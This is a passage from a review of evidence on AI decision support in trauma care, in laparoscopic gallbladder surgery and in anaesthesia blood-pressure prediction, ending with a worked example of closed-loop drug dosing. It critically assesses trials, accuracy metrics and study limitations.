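The 37% is encouraging but uncertain. One observer, the study's first author, judged what the team would otherwise have forgotten, and the team might have taken some of those steps a minute later anyway. All the cases came from one hospital, and many injuries were fairly minor. Of the 21 patients with a usable injury severity score, only five scored 16 or more, a common threshold for major trauma.

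Perceived workload was 35.0 out of 100 with TraumaFlow and 34.7 without it. The second figure comes from only ten cases, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points in either direction. Some doctors complained that the frequent prompts and detailed data entry added to their effort.

Record-keeping improved more clearly. Doctors completed an average of 20.5 out of 25 items with TraumaFlow and 18.4 on the paper form for the same patients. They filled in the paper form second and may have taken less care over it, but forms from 30 patients treated just before the study averaged 18.6. Those earlier forms involved different patients and some different doctors, and they can't show whether TraumaFlow improved treatment. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes.

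### DecAide and the choice of display

Instead of prompting the team, a system can organise the patient's data on a screen and leave the conclusion to the doctor. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 35 clinicians from six American health systems. The experiment used a prototype called DecAide and 12 scripted scenarios based on injured children whose need for treatment had been hard to judge.

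In each scenario, clinicians heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half while watching the child's vital signs. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. In three scenarios they had no further help. In another three, a display summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment after the report ended. The researchers wrote the output themselves, without using a real AI, so that they could make 3 of the 12 recommendations shown to each clinician wrong.

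According to Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, clinicians were right 55.8% of the time with the data alone, 56.3% with an AI summary added, and 64.4% with both the summary and an AI recommendation. Guessing would give 50%, which shows how hard the cases were. After adjustment for factors such as the difficulty of the decision, recommendations raised the odds of a correct answer by 80% compared with the data alone. The direct comparison between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation was inconclusive.

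Mastrianni and colleagues measured decision time as a share of the time allowed and found no significant difference between the three displays for either first or final answers. Clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing any findings from the physical examination.

These early answers make it doubtful that the recommendations produced the whole gain. When clinicians chose their final answer before the recommendation appeared, they were correct 64% of the time, compared with 56% for equally early answers in the scenarios without AI. After a recommendation appeared, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 16 of 408 decisions. This could add at most 4 percentage points, less than half of the 8.6-point gain. Chance may explain some of the rest, or clinicians may have thought harder because they expected the system to check them.

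Wrong recommendations rarely led clinicians to abandon a right answer. The system gave wrong recommendations for 102 decisions, but in 31 of these the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, clinicians gave 36 right answers and 34 wrong ones, and ran out of time once. They had already chosen 26 of the 34 wrong answers before seeing the recommendation. Clinicians who already had the right answer kept it 29 times and switched to a wrong one twice. In the 12 cases where the clinician had not yet answered, half of the answers were wrong.

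Automation bias was therefore rare in this experiment, but the conditions made it less likely. The researchers had warned participants that the system could make mistakes, and most participants had already given an answer before they saw its recommendation. Clinicians more often ignored good advice. In 66 decisions, a clinician who had given a wrong answer then saw a correct recommendation, and in 51 of them the clinician kept the wrong answer. As with POTTER, people using the tool did worse than the tool alone, which gave correct recommendations 75% of the time.

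### A language model for ambulance calls

Before a patient arrives, a hospital decides how large a trauma team to assemble, often based on a rushed phone or radio call. *Trauma triage is challenging* (Goldbaum, 2026) describes a University at Buffalo study that tested whether a language model could extract the important facts from such calls. The study covered 133 emergency activations for children.

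More than 98% of the words in the call transcripts were non-medical. The model shortened the transcripts by about 80%, picking out details such as how the injury happened, vital signs and any sign of bleeding. It also recommended a level of response. It was about as accurate as trauma staff. When staff had made a wrong decision, seeing the model's output tripled their odds of correcting it.

The practical effect of tripled odds depends on how often staff would have corrected their mistakes unaided. If they would have corrected 10%, the share rises to 25%, and if they would have corrected half, it rises to 75%. A hospital would also need to know how often staff abandon a correct decision after seeing a wrong recommendation.

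Balaji, Fox and Seger, three of the study's researchers, describe it as a retrospective review and call for further work on patient outcomes before widespread use. A live system would have to transcribe a noisy call while the ambulance was on its way. It couldn't recover a blood pressure the paramedic forgot to mention, but it could mark the value as missing so that someone asks for it.

Language models can also give too much weight to alarming words. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* tested them on real emergency department conversations, most of them calmer than a trauma call. In 62 cases, the three best models all gave the same answer and disagreed with the nurse. Reviewers attributed only four of those disagreements to the nurse. The models often rated minor injuries as urgent when the conversation mentioned pain or bleeding. Those models are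 now more than a year old, but the result suggests that agreement between several models does not prove they are right.

### When to show a recommendation

The main argument for showing only organised information is that it leaves doctors free to reason for themselves. One surgical resident in the DecAide experiment said junior doctors might be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. Others worried that overruling it could cause distrust within the team.

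But a summary can mislead too, because somebody has to choose what to highlight and what to leave out. Participants worried less about the summary than about the recommendations, and one called it "pretty objective", so they may also check it less carefully. The DecAide summary improved accuracy by only half a percentage point, although the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Many doctors also want more than a summary. In an earlier survey by Mastrianni and colleagues, 17 of 19 physicians said a support system should show recommended interventions.

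The case for recommendations is strong for routine steps. A doctor can check in seconds whether the patient has two intravenous lines, and an unnecessary reminder does little direct harm. But too many unnecessary reminders could lead the team to stop reading the screen.

For transfusion and brain surgery, a wrong recommendation is harder to spot and can do much more damage, so it seems better for the system to show the organised data first, including what is still missing, and add its recommendation after the team leader has formed a plan. DecAide worked roughly this way, and few clinicians followed its bad advice.

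Waiting for the leader's plan delays the recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation is more likely to influence treatment but rests on less information, while a later one may be more accurate but arrive after the team has committed to a treatment. If a child is bleeding internally and nobody has noticed, waiting would defeat the purpose of the system, so it should immediately warn of possible bleeding and show the findings behind the warning, even if the recommendation to transfuse comes later.

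## Camera-based guidance during keyhole surgery

Camera-based guidance is meant to keep the 78-year-old woman's surgeon from cutting the wrong duct. Most of the research is on keyhole gallbladder removal, and much of it was done in planned operations.

### Bile duct injury as an error of perception

Major bile duct injury is rare, occurring in 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026). Counts that include smaller injuries and bile leaks range from 0.4% to 1.5%. These complications can lead to infection in the abdomen, scarring that blocks the duct, repeated procedures and death.

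The main evidence on why surgeons injure bile ducts is a 2003 analysis by Way and colleagues, which *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The analysis covered 252 injuries, using operative records and 22 videotapes. In 97% of cases, the primary cause was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the small duct of the gallbladder. Failures of technical skill accounted for the other 3%. A surgeon under this illusion may dissect neatly, place the clips well and cut without sensing that anything is wrong.

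The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because Way and colleagues had no video for most of the injuries and knew how every operation had ended. But the mechanism explains why steadier hands would prevent few of these injuries and a second opinion on the camera image might prevent more.

The software's second opinion is only partly independent of the surgeon's, because it learns from images that surgeons have labelled and works from the same flat picture. If traction on the gallbladder pulls the two ducts into one line, both the surgeon and the software may misidentify them. Cosma and colleagues note that the surgeon can also draw on the feel of the tissue, earlier scans and knowledge of unusual anatomy, while most current systems have only the video.

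### The critical view of safety

Strasberg and colleagues described the critical view of safety in 1995 as a defence against this illusion. Before cutting anything, the surgeon has to meet three conditions:

- Fat and fibrous tissue no longer cover the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver, and the liver itself.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
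- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The two structures should be the cystic duct and its artery. The common bile duct doesn't enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has mistaken it for the cystic duct should be unable to complete the view.

Guidelines everywhere recommend the critical view of safety (CVS), but Mascagni and colleagues cite video audits in which surgeons had correctly achieved it in only 9% to 16% of operations. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared surgeons' written reports with the videos of 279 operations at a hospital in Tel Aviv. Three expert surgeons watched every video twice, and their majority judgment was treated as correct. The experts found the critical view in 74% of operations, while the reports recorded it in 92.5%. In 66 operations, the view was missing and the report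 clearly stated whether it had been achieved. The reports were almost useless as a safety check in this study, because 59 of those 66 wrongly recorded the view as achieved.

Commercial software that analysed the same videos correctly identified 62 of the 72 operations without the critical view. It also rejected 63 of the 207 operations in which the experts had accepted the view, so its "not achieved" verdict was wrong about half the time. That error rate is tolerable if a colleague reviews the flagged videos the next day, but a live alarm would interrupt many surgeons who had done nothing wrong. The software was weakest on the third condition, counting the structures that enter the gallbladder, which is also the most direct test for a mistaken duct. It matched the experts on this condition in 71% of operations, compared with about 90% for each of the other two.

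The Tel Aviv rate of 74% is far above the 9% to 16% in the earlier audits. Stricter judging in those audits may explain some of the gap, but the hospital had also run an improvement programme with the same software, and its rate rose from 39% to 69% within three months of that programme. Although this before-and-after comparison had no control group, it suggests that feedback between operations may help surgeons even without a display in the operating room.

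### From a video frame to a coloured overlay

Most coloured overlays depend on image segmentation, which means assigning every pixel in an image to a category such as liver, gallbladder or duct.

Developers begin with recorded operations. Surgeons choose still frames and outline the structures, which gives each pixel a correct label. A neural network predicts the labels, and a program measures how far the predictions differ from the surgeons' outlines and makes small adjustments to the network to reduce the difference. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

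During an operation, the computer processes the camera's video one frame at a time. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels. For each pixel, the network calculates a probability for every category, for example 0.5 for cystic duct, 0.3 for common bile duct and 0.2 for fat. The program usually tints the pixel with the colour of the most probable category, then sends the picture to the screen.

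The final step discards the model's confidence, which the surgeon might want to know. A pixel with a 0.5 probability of being cystic duct gets the same solid colour as one with a 0.99 probability. Cosma and colleagues recommend that displays show confidence and distinguish structures visible on camera from regions the software has inferred.

Slow processing can also make the markings trail behind the anatomy when the camera or the tissue moves. One landmark system in their review took 0.179 seconds per image, which is four or five frames of video at 25 frames a second. The lag is harmless while the picture is still.

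### Overlap scores and the duct they can hide

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that both the surgeon and the software marked by the area that either of them marked. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0. Suppose each marks 1,000 pixels as duct and they agree on 700. Together they mark 1,300 different pixels, so the IoU is 700/1,300, or 0.54.

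Many studies instead report the Dice score, also called F1, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The same pair of outlines gets a Dice score of 1,400/2,000, or 0.70. Comparing one study's Dice score with another's IoU therefore unfairly favours the first. Surgeons' outlines also differ from one another. In one study of the cystic duct and artery, the IoU between human annotators was 0.70, and the software's was 0.65.

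Software can have a good average score even if it misses one structure completely. Suppose its IoU is 0.95 each for the liver, gallbladder and instruments, 0.90 for fat and 0 for the common bile duct. Its mean IoU is 0.75, which would look respectable. Pixel accuracy is even more misleading, because the duct fills so little of the picture that missing it barely lowers the score.

Real results show the same weakness for small structures. An early system in the review by Cosma and colleagues scored 0.32 for the common bile duct and 0.07 for the cystic duct on average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two expert surgeons nevertheless judged its landmarks valid in 22 of 23 test videos. Expert approval of a video is a looser test than checking whether the software found the duct in each frame.

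A high accuracy figure can also hide false detections. Another system looked for the common bile duct in 499 short clips from operations that used a fluorescent dye. It found the duct in 465 of the 468 clips that showed it, but also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 clips that did not. Its accuracy was still 94% because so few clips lacked a visible duct.

Some high scores result from how developers split their data. Neighbouring frames from one operation are nearly identical, so if some go into training and others into testing, the software is tested on images that almost match those it was trained on. One network reached a mean IoU of 0.96 after a random split of this kind, then missed large parts of the anatomy on another set of images.

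### Safe zones and alert zones

An anatomical overlay shows where a structure is, while a zone display marks where expert surgeons would or would not dissect. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Go" zone as the part of the hepatocystic triangle next to the gallbladder, where dissection is unlikely to cause a major injury. The "No-Go" zone lies deeper and includes the tissue around the main bile duct. The area between the two zones is unlabelled.

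GoNoGoNet marked dangerous areas more accurately than safe ones. In its first tests, its Dice scores were 0.83 for the No-Go zone and 0.70 for the Go zone. On operations from outside the development data, they were 0.80 and 0.58. In that second test, it marked only 52% of the area that experts considered safe, although its overall accuracy was 92%. Marking other tissue as safe is more dangerous than missing safe tissue, which mostly slows the operation. A rough calculation from the second test's scores suggests that about a third of the area it marked as Go lay outside the experts' Go zone, though some of that area was presumably unlabelled rather than No-Go.

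Researchers later ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons in the injury group had dissected more outside the Go zone, which supports the idea behind the display. But some of the movements that caused the injuries took place inside the Go zone, so a surgeon who stayed inside it could still have injured those patients.

In a pilot study from Keio University in Tokyo, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks the surface of the gallbladder and an "alert zone", the tissue around the bile duct below a line between fixed landmarks on the liver and gallbladder. International guidelines for inflamed gallbladders advise surgeons to stay above that line. The team trained the system on 73 videos and tested it on 100 frames from 10 others.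 The mean overlap between the system's markings and the reference markings, measured as intersection over union (IoU), where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.70 for the alert zone and 0.74 for the gallbladder surface.

Ten trainees then watched ten-second clips, some with the overlay and some without, and answered questions about the last frame.

| Task | Correct without overlay | Correct with overlay |
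|---|---|---|
| Judging a safe place for the first cut | 58% | 90% |
| Recognising the edge of the gallbladder surface | 70% | 92% |

These are large gains for trainees who had typically done 60 to 80 gallbladder removals, but each percentage is based on only about 50 answers. The paper's discussion gives different figures, 64% and 62% without the overlay and 90% and 88% with it. Both sets of figures favour the overlay, but a reader can't tell which is right.

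The test was partly circular because an expert surgeon set the questions according to the same safe-dissection principles that the overlay displays, so trainees could improve by reading the answer off the screen. This help is still useful if the displayed boundary is in the right place, but the pilot did not test whether staying above it prevents injuries. The "external validation" in the abstract is also weaker than the term implies, because it compared the software with a second surgeon's labels on videos from the same hospital.

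Keio's display also colours the alert zone green, an odd choice because many people would read green as permission. Cosma and colleagues warn against any "green-light" design that seems to authorise cutting, since an overlay that looks certain but is wrong can reinforce a surgeon's mistake. In another offline experiment, an anatomical overlay changed 27% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers judged 70% of those changes safer, so about 8 in every 100 answers changed without being judged safer.

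### How close the software is to routine use

Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and examined 39 reports that directly developed or evaluated camera-based guidance systems for gallbladder removal. They classified each report by the most advanced kind of evidence it offered.

| Most advanced evidence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Offline or internal testing | 24 |
| Testing on later cases, at another hospital or at several hospitals | 8 |
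| Live feasibility in the operating room | 6 |
| Surveillance after introduction into practice | 1 |

None of the 39 studies showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients, and no trial had randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to operations with or without the software. The only surveillance report followed the use of SurgSmart, which scores the critical view, at three hospitals. Scores improved for 15 of 18 surgeons, but the report had no comparison group.

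Even 39 overstates the amount of independent evidence, because four research programmes produced many of the reports, often by testing successive versions of one system or reusing the same public videos.

The live studies are small, and their easy cases make the software look better than it is. In 40 planned operations, one system detected the critical view every time, and three surgeons agreed. The study couldn't test whether the system would notice a missing view, because none was missing. Another system, also in 40 planned operations, recognised 33 of the 34 views that surgeons considered complete and all six they considered incomplete. With only six incomplete views, the true rate at which the software wrongly approves them could still be as high as 39%.

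BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room a step closer to reality* argues that surgeons and engineers need to understand better how to present predictions during an operation before anyone promotes clinical use. It comes from the team behind the first early-stage clinical evaluation of live AI assistance for gallbladder removal.

### The London brain operation

Surgeons have also used live overlays outside gallbladder surgery. LNWH's *Eureka moment for surgeon*, a hospital trust's own account, describes a London surgeon who used a colour-coding system while removing part of a woman's bowel. He compared it to an "extra arm", though this is one user's impression. A brain operation in London attracted far more attention. *World-first* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reported that AI had guided live brain surgery and that the operation had saved a man's sight.

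University College London (UCL) and its partner hospital trust, UCLH, made a narrower claim in places. Their joint statement, which Human Progress reproduces, describes the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery, as part of a clinical trial. In the opening sentence they credit this use of AI with protecting the patient's sight, but later they credit the operation. Only the later claim is well supported, because surgeons routinely remove such tumours without AI and we can't tell from one patient what would have happened without the overlay.

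*Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the operation took place in May, though the hospital announced it on 27 August 2026. The surgeons passed a camera through the nose to reach a tumour of the pituitary, a marble-sized gland at the base of the brain. Software trained on hundreds of earlier operations highlighted nearby nerves and blood vessels. The surgeons kept full control throughout, according to the hospital trust's statement in Global News' *Surgeons successfully complete 1st-ever AI-assisted brain tumour removal*.

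The operation was not an emergency. dpa-AFX's *Tumor Removed In First Live AI-assisted Sight-saving Brain Surgery* reports that doctors had found the tumour, about 11 mm across, in December 2024. A trial registration that closely matches the project, copied on Syfrah (2026), lists the feasibility of live video analysis as its primary outcome. Patient.info gives a target of 30 patients. This is probably the same trial, but its registered start date, 1 June, is after the operation. If so, its main result will show whether the system works during surgery, but 30 patients will be too few to show whether more people keep their sight.

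### Inflammation, blood and smoke

A surgeon removing a healthy-looking gallbladder can usually see the ducts without help. Acute inflammation blurs the borders between structures, and scarring may pull the gallbladder against the main bile duct. Software that identifies the anatomy would be most useful in these cases, but the camera image also gives it the fewest visible cues.

When blood covers the duct, the image no longer contains the pixels used to recognise it. Smoke from the instruments that cut and seal tissue with heat lowers contrast across the whole image. Inflammation is a subtler problem because the duct may still be visible but look unlike the ducts in the training images. The network will still assign those pixels some label unless its designers have built in abstention, which withholds the output when the image is poor.

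Developers have often excluded such operations from their studies. Of the 25 studies that Corallino and colleagues reviewed, ten excluded patients or videos because of marked inflammation, bleeding or a poor view, including Nakanuma's live test in ten patients. The Keio team excluded moderate and severe inflammation and trained its system on frames without blur, mist or water droplets. The ten patients in its test lost an average of 9 mL of blood, about two teaspoons. The 78-year-old woman, whose gallbladder wall may be dying, would almost certainly not have qualified.

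Researchers made these exclusions for a practical reason as well as to keep the data clean. When inflammation is severe, trying to complete the critical view can be dangerous, so the surgeon may remove only part of the gallbladder or change to open surgery (conversion). Several studies excluded such operations because they don't follow the standard steps. As a result, the software has had few examples of when a surgeon should stop trying to complete the critical view.

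Dayan and colleagues offer some of the best figures on how performance falls in more severe disease, because 83.5% of their videos showed it. The software's AUROC for the critical view was 0.87 in mild disease and 0.76 in severe disease. For the first condition alone, a cleared triangle, which inflammation makes the hardest to judge, it fell from 0.96 to 0.66, not far above guessing. The software itself graded severity, so some videos may be in the wrong group, and only 46 were in the mild group, but the drop is still large.

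A few teams have worked directly on difficult images. One trained a network to outline scar tissue in 21 patients with acute inflammation and reached a Dice score of 0.61. Another used a program that converts a bloody image into an artificial clean one before segmentation. This improved the match with experts' outlines, but the test covered only 99 images from 20 patients. The method is also risky because the artificial image shows a plausible surface under the blood, and the duct may not be where that image suggests.

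Fluorescent dye is an alternative to software alone. The liver passes the dye into the bile, and a special camera shows the ducts glowing. Because the signal comes from the patient's own ducts, it can reveal anatomy that ordinary video doesn't show. But Sonoda and colleagues note that the dye works poorly when a stone blocks the cystic duct or inflammation has thickened the gallbladder wall, both common in emergencies. Cosma and colleagues found no evidence that AI combined with the dye is better than the dye alone.

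### The size of trial needed to show fewer injuries

The rarity of bile duct injury makes a benefit very hard to prove. Suppose the usual risk of a major injury is 0.3% and an overlay halves it to 0.15%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

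Here p₁ is 0.003 and p₂ is 0.0015, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The trial would need about 15,660 patients per group, or just over 31,000 in total. Researchers would expect about 47 injuries in the group without the overlay and 23 or 24 in the group with it. Sonoda and colleagues report that surgeons in Japan performed 118,825 keyhole gallbladder removals in 2023, so the trial's sample would be more than a quarter of the country's total for that year.

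Halving the risk is also an optimistic assumption. If the overlay prevented only a quarter of injuries, the trial would need about 73,000 patients per group. A trial limited to patients with inflamed gallbladders could be smaller if injuries are more common among them. If the overlay cut their risk from 0.6% to 0.3%, the trial would need about 7,800 patients per group, though recruiting them at night, minutes before surgery, would be harder.

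Surgeons may also learn from the overlay and operate differently even when it is off, which would make its effect harder to measure by comparing one surgeon's patients with and without it. Cosma and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals, or the dates on which hospitals switch the system on, and using registries to find later injuries. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so these designs usually need even more patients.

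A trial that counted completed critical views instead of injuries could be far smaller. If researchers randomised individual patients, they would need just under 100 per group to detect a rise in the completion rate from 40% to 60%. A few hospitals could run such a trial within a year or so, with independent surgeons judging the videos. The trial would show whether the overlay changes what surgeons do, but not whether those changes prevent injuries.

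## Blood pressure warnings and automatic drug control

While the surgeon works on the gallbladder, the anaesthetist has to keep the 78-year-old woman's blood pressure high enough to supply her brain, heart and kidneys. The pressure can drop within minutes, and software can either warn the anaesthetist beforehand or adjust a drug's dose automatically.

### From the pulse wave to a warning

The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, is a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means that low blood pressure (hypotension) is more likely in the next few minutes. The data usually come from a sensor on a thin tube in an artery. The sensor continuously records the pressure as a wave that rises and falls with each heartbeat. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, the software combines 23 features of this wave into the score.

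The index defines hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a whole heartbeat, so it lies between the two numbers of an ordinary blood pressure reading. The alarm usually sounds at an index of 85, though some trials have used 80 or 70. A lower threshold gives more warning time but more false alarms.

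The first accuracy figures were high. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a review, describes how Hatib and colleagues developed and tested the index on recordings from 554 surgical and intensive care patients. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 92% five minutes before hypotension, and 88% and 87% fifteen minutes before.

### Two trials in 2020 with opposite results

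*Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues, 2020) reports the HYPE trial in Amsterdam, which tested whether anaesthetists could use these warnings to prevent hypotension. The trial randomised 68 patients having planned surgery to standard care or to care with the index and a treatment protocol, and 60 completed it.

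The median time in hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. Wijnberge and colleagues also measured how far the pressure fell, using a time-weighted average, which multiplies the depth of hypotension by its duration and divides by the length of the operation. A patient who spends 10 minutes at 55 mmHg, which is 10 mmHg below the limit, during a 250-minute operation scores 0.4 mmHg. The median score was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it.

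This is a large effect, but the trial was small and the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index. Only the index group had a treatment protocol, so the trial can't separate the value of the prediction from the value of clear instructions.

A larger trial by Maheshwari and colleagues, published the same year, randomised 214 patients and found no difference in hypotension. The median time-weighted average was 0.14 mmHg in both groups. Patients monitored without the index therefore had far less hypotension than the Amsterdam control group, and nearly as little as the Amsterdam patients monitored with the index. The index may help where anaesthetists tolerate a lot of hypotension but add little where they already treat it promptly, which could explain the conflicting results.

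### More drugs, no fewer complications

Anaesthetists want to prevent hypotension mainly because patients who have it during surgery more often suffer kidney and heart damage afterwards. The largest trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index therefore counted kidney injuries. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) compared 459 patients treated using the index with 458 treated according to local practice, at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. When the index rose above 80, a protocol guided the anaesthetist to give fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure (a vasopressor) or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

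| Outcome | With the index | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Drugs to support blood pressure during surgery | 89.1% | 76.9% |

None of the differences in patient outcomes was statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect on the kidneys, because the result is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in the risk of kidney injury to a 49% increase. The researchers had assumed a kidney injury rate of 10% under standard care, but the actual rate was lower, so the trial had less statistical power than they intended.

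The difference in drug use shows that the index changed treatment, unlike the risk score in the Maastricht trial. Among patients who received the vasopressor ephedrine, the median dose was also higher in the index group, at 30 mg compared with 18 mg. But Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not measure time in hypotension or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so it is unclear whether the extra drugs failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

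A smaller trial points to the second explanation. *Year in Review 2025*, a review of heart anaesthesia research, reports that Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery. Patients in the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 had kidney injuries, compared with 3 of 71 in the standard group. These numbers are far too small to suggest harm, but they show no sign of a benefit either.

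The main addition in 2026 was a meta-analysis by Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*. It pooled eight earlier trials of abdominal surgery, with 1,534 patients, and found no difference in kidney injury. This result is only partly independent of the 917-patient trial, which probably supplied about 60% of those patients.

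Edwards Lifesciences also began its own multicentre trial, which focused mainly on complications after surgery. The registry entry, *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, lists the trial as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled. The company does not appear to have published the results.

### Whether preventing hypotension protects organs

Hypotension may cause less organ damage than the correlation between them suggests. Frail patients with diseased blood vessels are more prone to both drops in blood pressure and kidney damage, so some would have had kidney damage even if their pressure had stayed normal.

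Two large trials tested this by changing pressure targets without using the index. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes both. IMPROVE-multi tested a pressure target tailored to each patient, randomising 1,142 patients having planned major abdominal surgery at 15 German centres. PRETREAT set higher targets for patients at greater risk of hypotension. *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* gives these targets as 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, while anaesthetists in the comparison group generally tried to stay above 65. Neither approach improved patients' outcomes.

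Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues do cite an earlier trial, INPRESS, in which managing each patient's blood pressure individually reduced organ dysfunction after abdominal surgery. None of these results shows that an anaesthetist can safely leave severe hypotension untreated, because patients in the comparison groups were also treated when their pressure fell. The trials tested whether treating earlier, or aiming for a higher pressure, improves on ordinary good care. If the improvement is only slight, even a perfect warning system could prevent few complications.

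### The criticism of the training data

Critics of the index argue that it adds almost no information to the blood pressure already on the monitor. They first point out that the developers, in choosing recordings, labelled periods below 65 mmHg as hypotension and periods above 75 mmHg as normal, and left out readings in between.

Suppose that 100 patients have a pressure of 72 mmHg (invented numbers). Over the next few minutes, 30 fall below 65, which counts as hypotension, and 70 stay at 72. The training data includes the 30 as examples of what comes before hypotension but leaves out the 70, because their pressure is too low to count as normal and too high to count as hypotension. Every patient at 72 in the selected data therefore develops hypotension, and the software learns that 72 is a reliable warning sign. It will look very accurate when tested on data selected in the same way, but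 in the operating room it will raise 70 false alarms for every 30 correct ones.

This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the outcome has influenced the choice of input data. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* describes the result as a "mirror effect", in which the index rises almost exactly as the current pressure falls. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match.

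*The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with a simple alarm that sounds when mean pressure falls to 72 mmHg. Hypotension followed 31.9% of the index's alarms and 32.9% of the simple alarms. The paper concludes that an alarm set at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the software.

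The developers have partly conceded the point about selection. In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, a conference abstract with several authors from Edwards Lifesciences, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the original validation left out the grey zone, and they reanalyse data from nine earlier studies with a method meant to reflect real clinical use. Other validation studies suggest that the index can rank patients well, with a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for predicting hypotension 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

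That reply deals with inflated accuracy better than it deals with redundancy. Current pressure predicts pressure five minutes later well, so an index that merely copied it would also have a high AUROC. To show that the index adds something, researchers have to compare it with a pressure alarm.

The most direct test is a randomised trial in planned surgery. Mulder, Florax and colleagues set out its design in advance in *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*. Florax (2024), in the thesis *Haemodynamics during surgery*, reports that the pressure alarm could effectively replace the index. A thesis deserves less weight than a full journal report, but this result fits the observational data.

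The criticism is also compatible with the benefit seen in Amsterdam. If the index behaves like an alarm set at about 72 mmHg, it prompts anaesthetists to act before the pressure falls to 65, which could well reduce hypotension. In that case, a hospital could get the same effect by raising the alarm threshold on its existing monitors.

### How a closed loop sets a dose

In closed-loop control, a device repeatedly measures something in the patient, compares it with a target and adjusts a drug to reduce the difference, which is called the error.

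A device that controls a vasopressor automatically usually measures blood pressure. One that controls an anaesthetic can use a number that is calculated from the brain's electrical activity and falls as anaesthesia deepens. One that controls fluid can use the variation in how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, because a large variation suggests that more fluid would help. The anaesthetist chooses the target value and can switch the device off.

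A standard method for turning the error into a dose is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It is a fixed formula that involves no machine learning:

dose = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the current error, ∫e dt is the error accumulated over time, and de/dt is how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd, which set how strongly the device reacts to each.

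Suppose the woman's target is a mean pressure of 75 mmHg and the device gives her noradrenaline, a common vasopressor. All the numbers in this example are invented. Her pressure is 65 mmHg, so the error is 10 mmHg, and it has been growing by 2 mmHg per minute. The accumulated error is 30 mmHg × minutes. The constants are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. A minute later, her pressure has risen to 71 mmHg.

| Part of the dose (micrograms per minute) | Pressure 65 | Pressure 71, one minute later |
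|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 0.2 × error | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Integral: 0.05 × accumulated error | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 |
| Derivative: 0.1 × change per minute | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 |
| Total | 3.7 | 2.05 |

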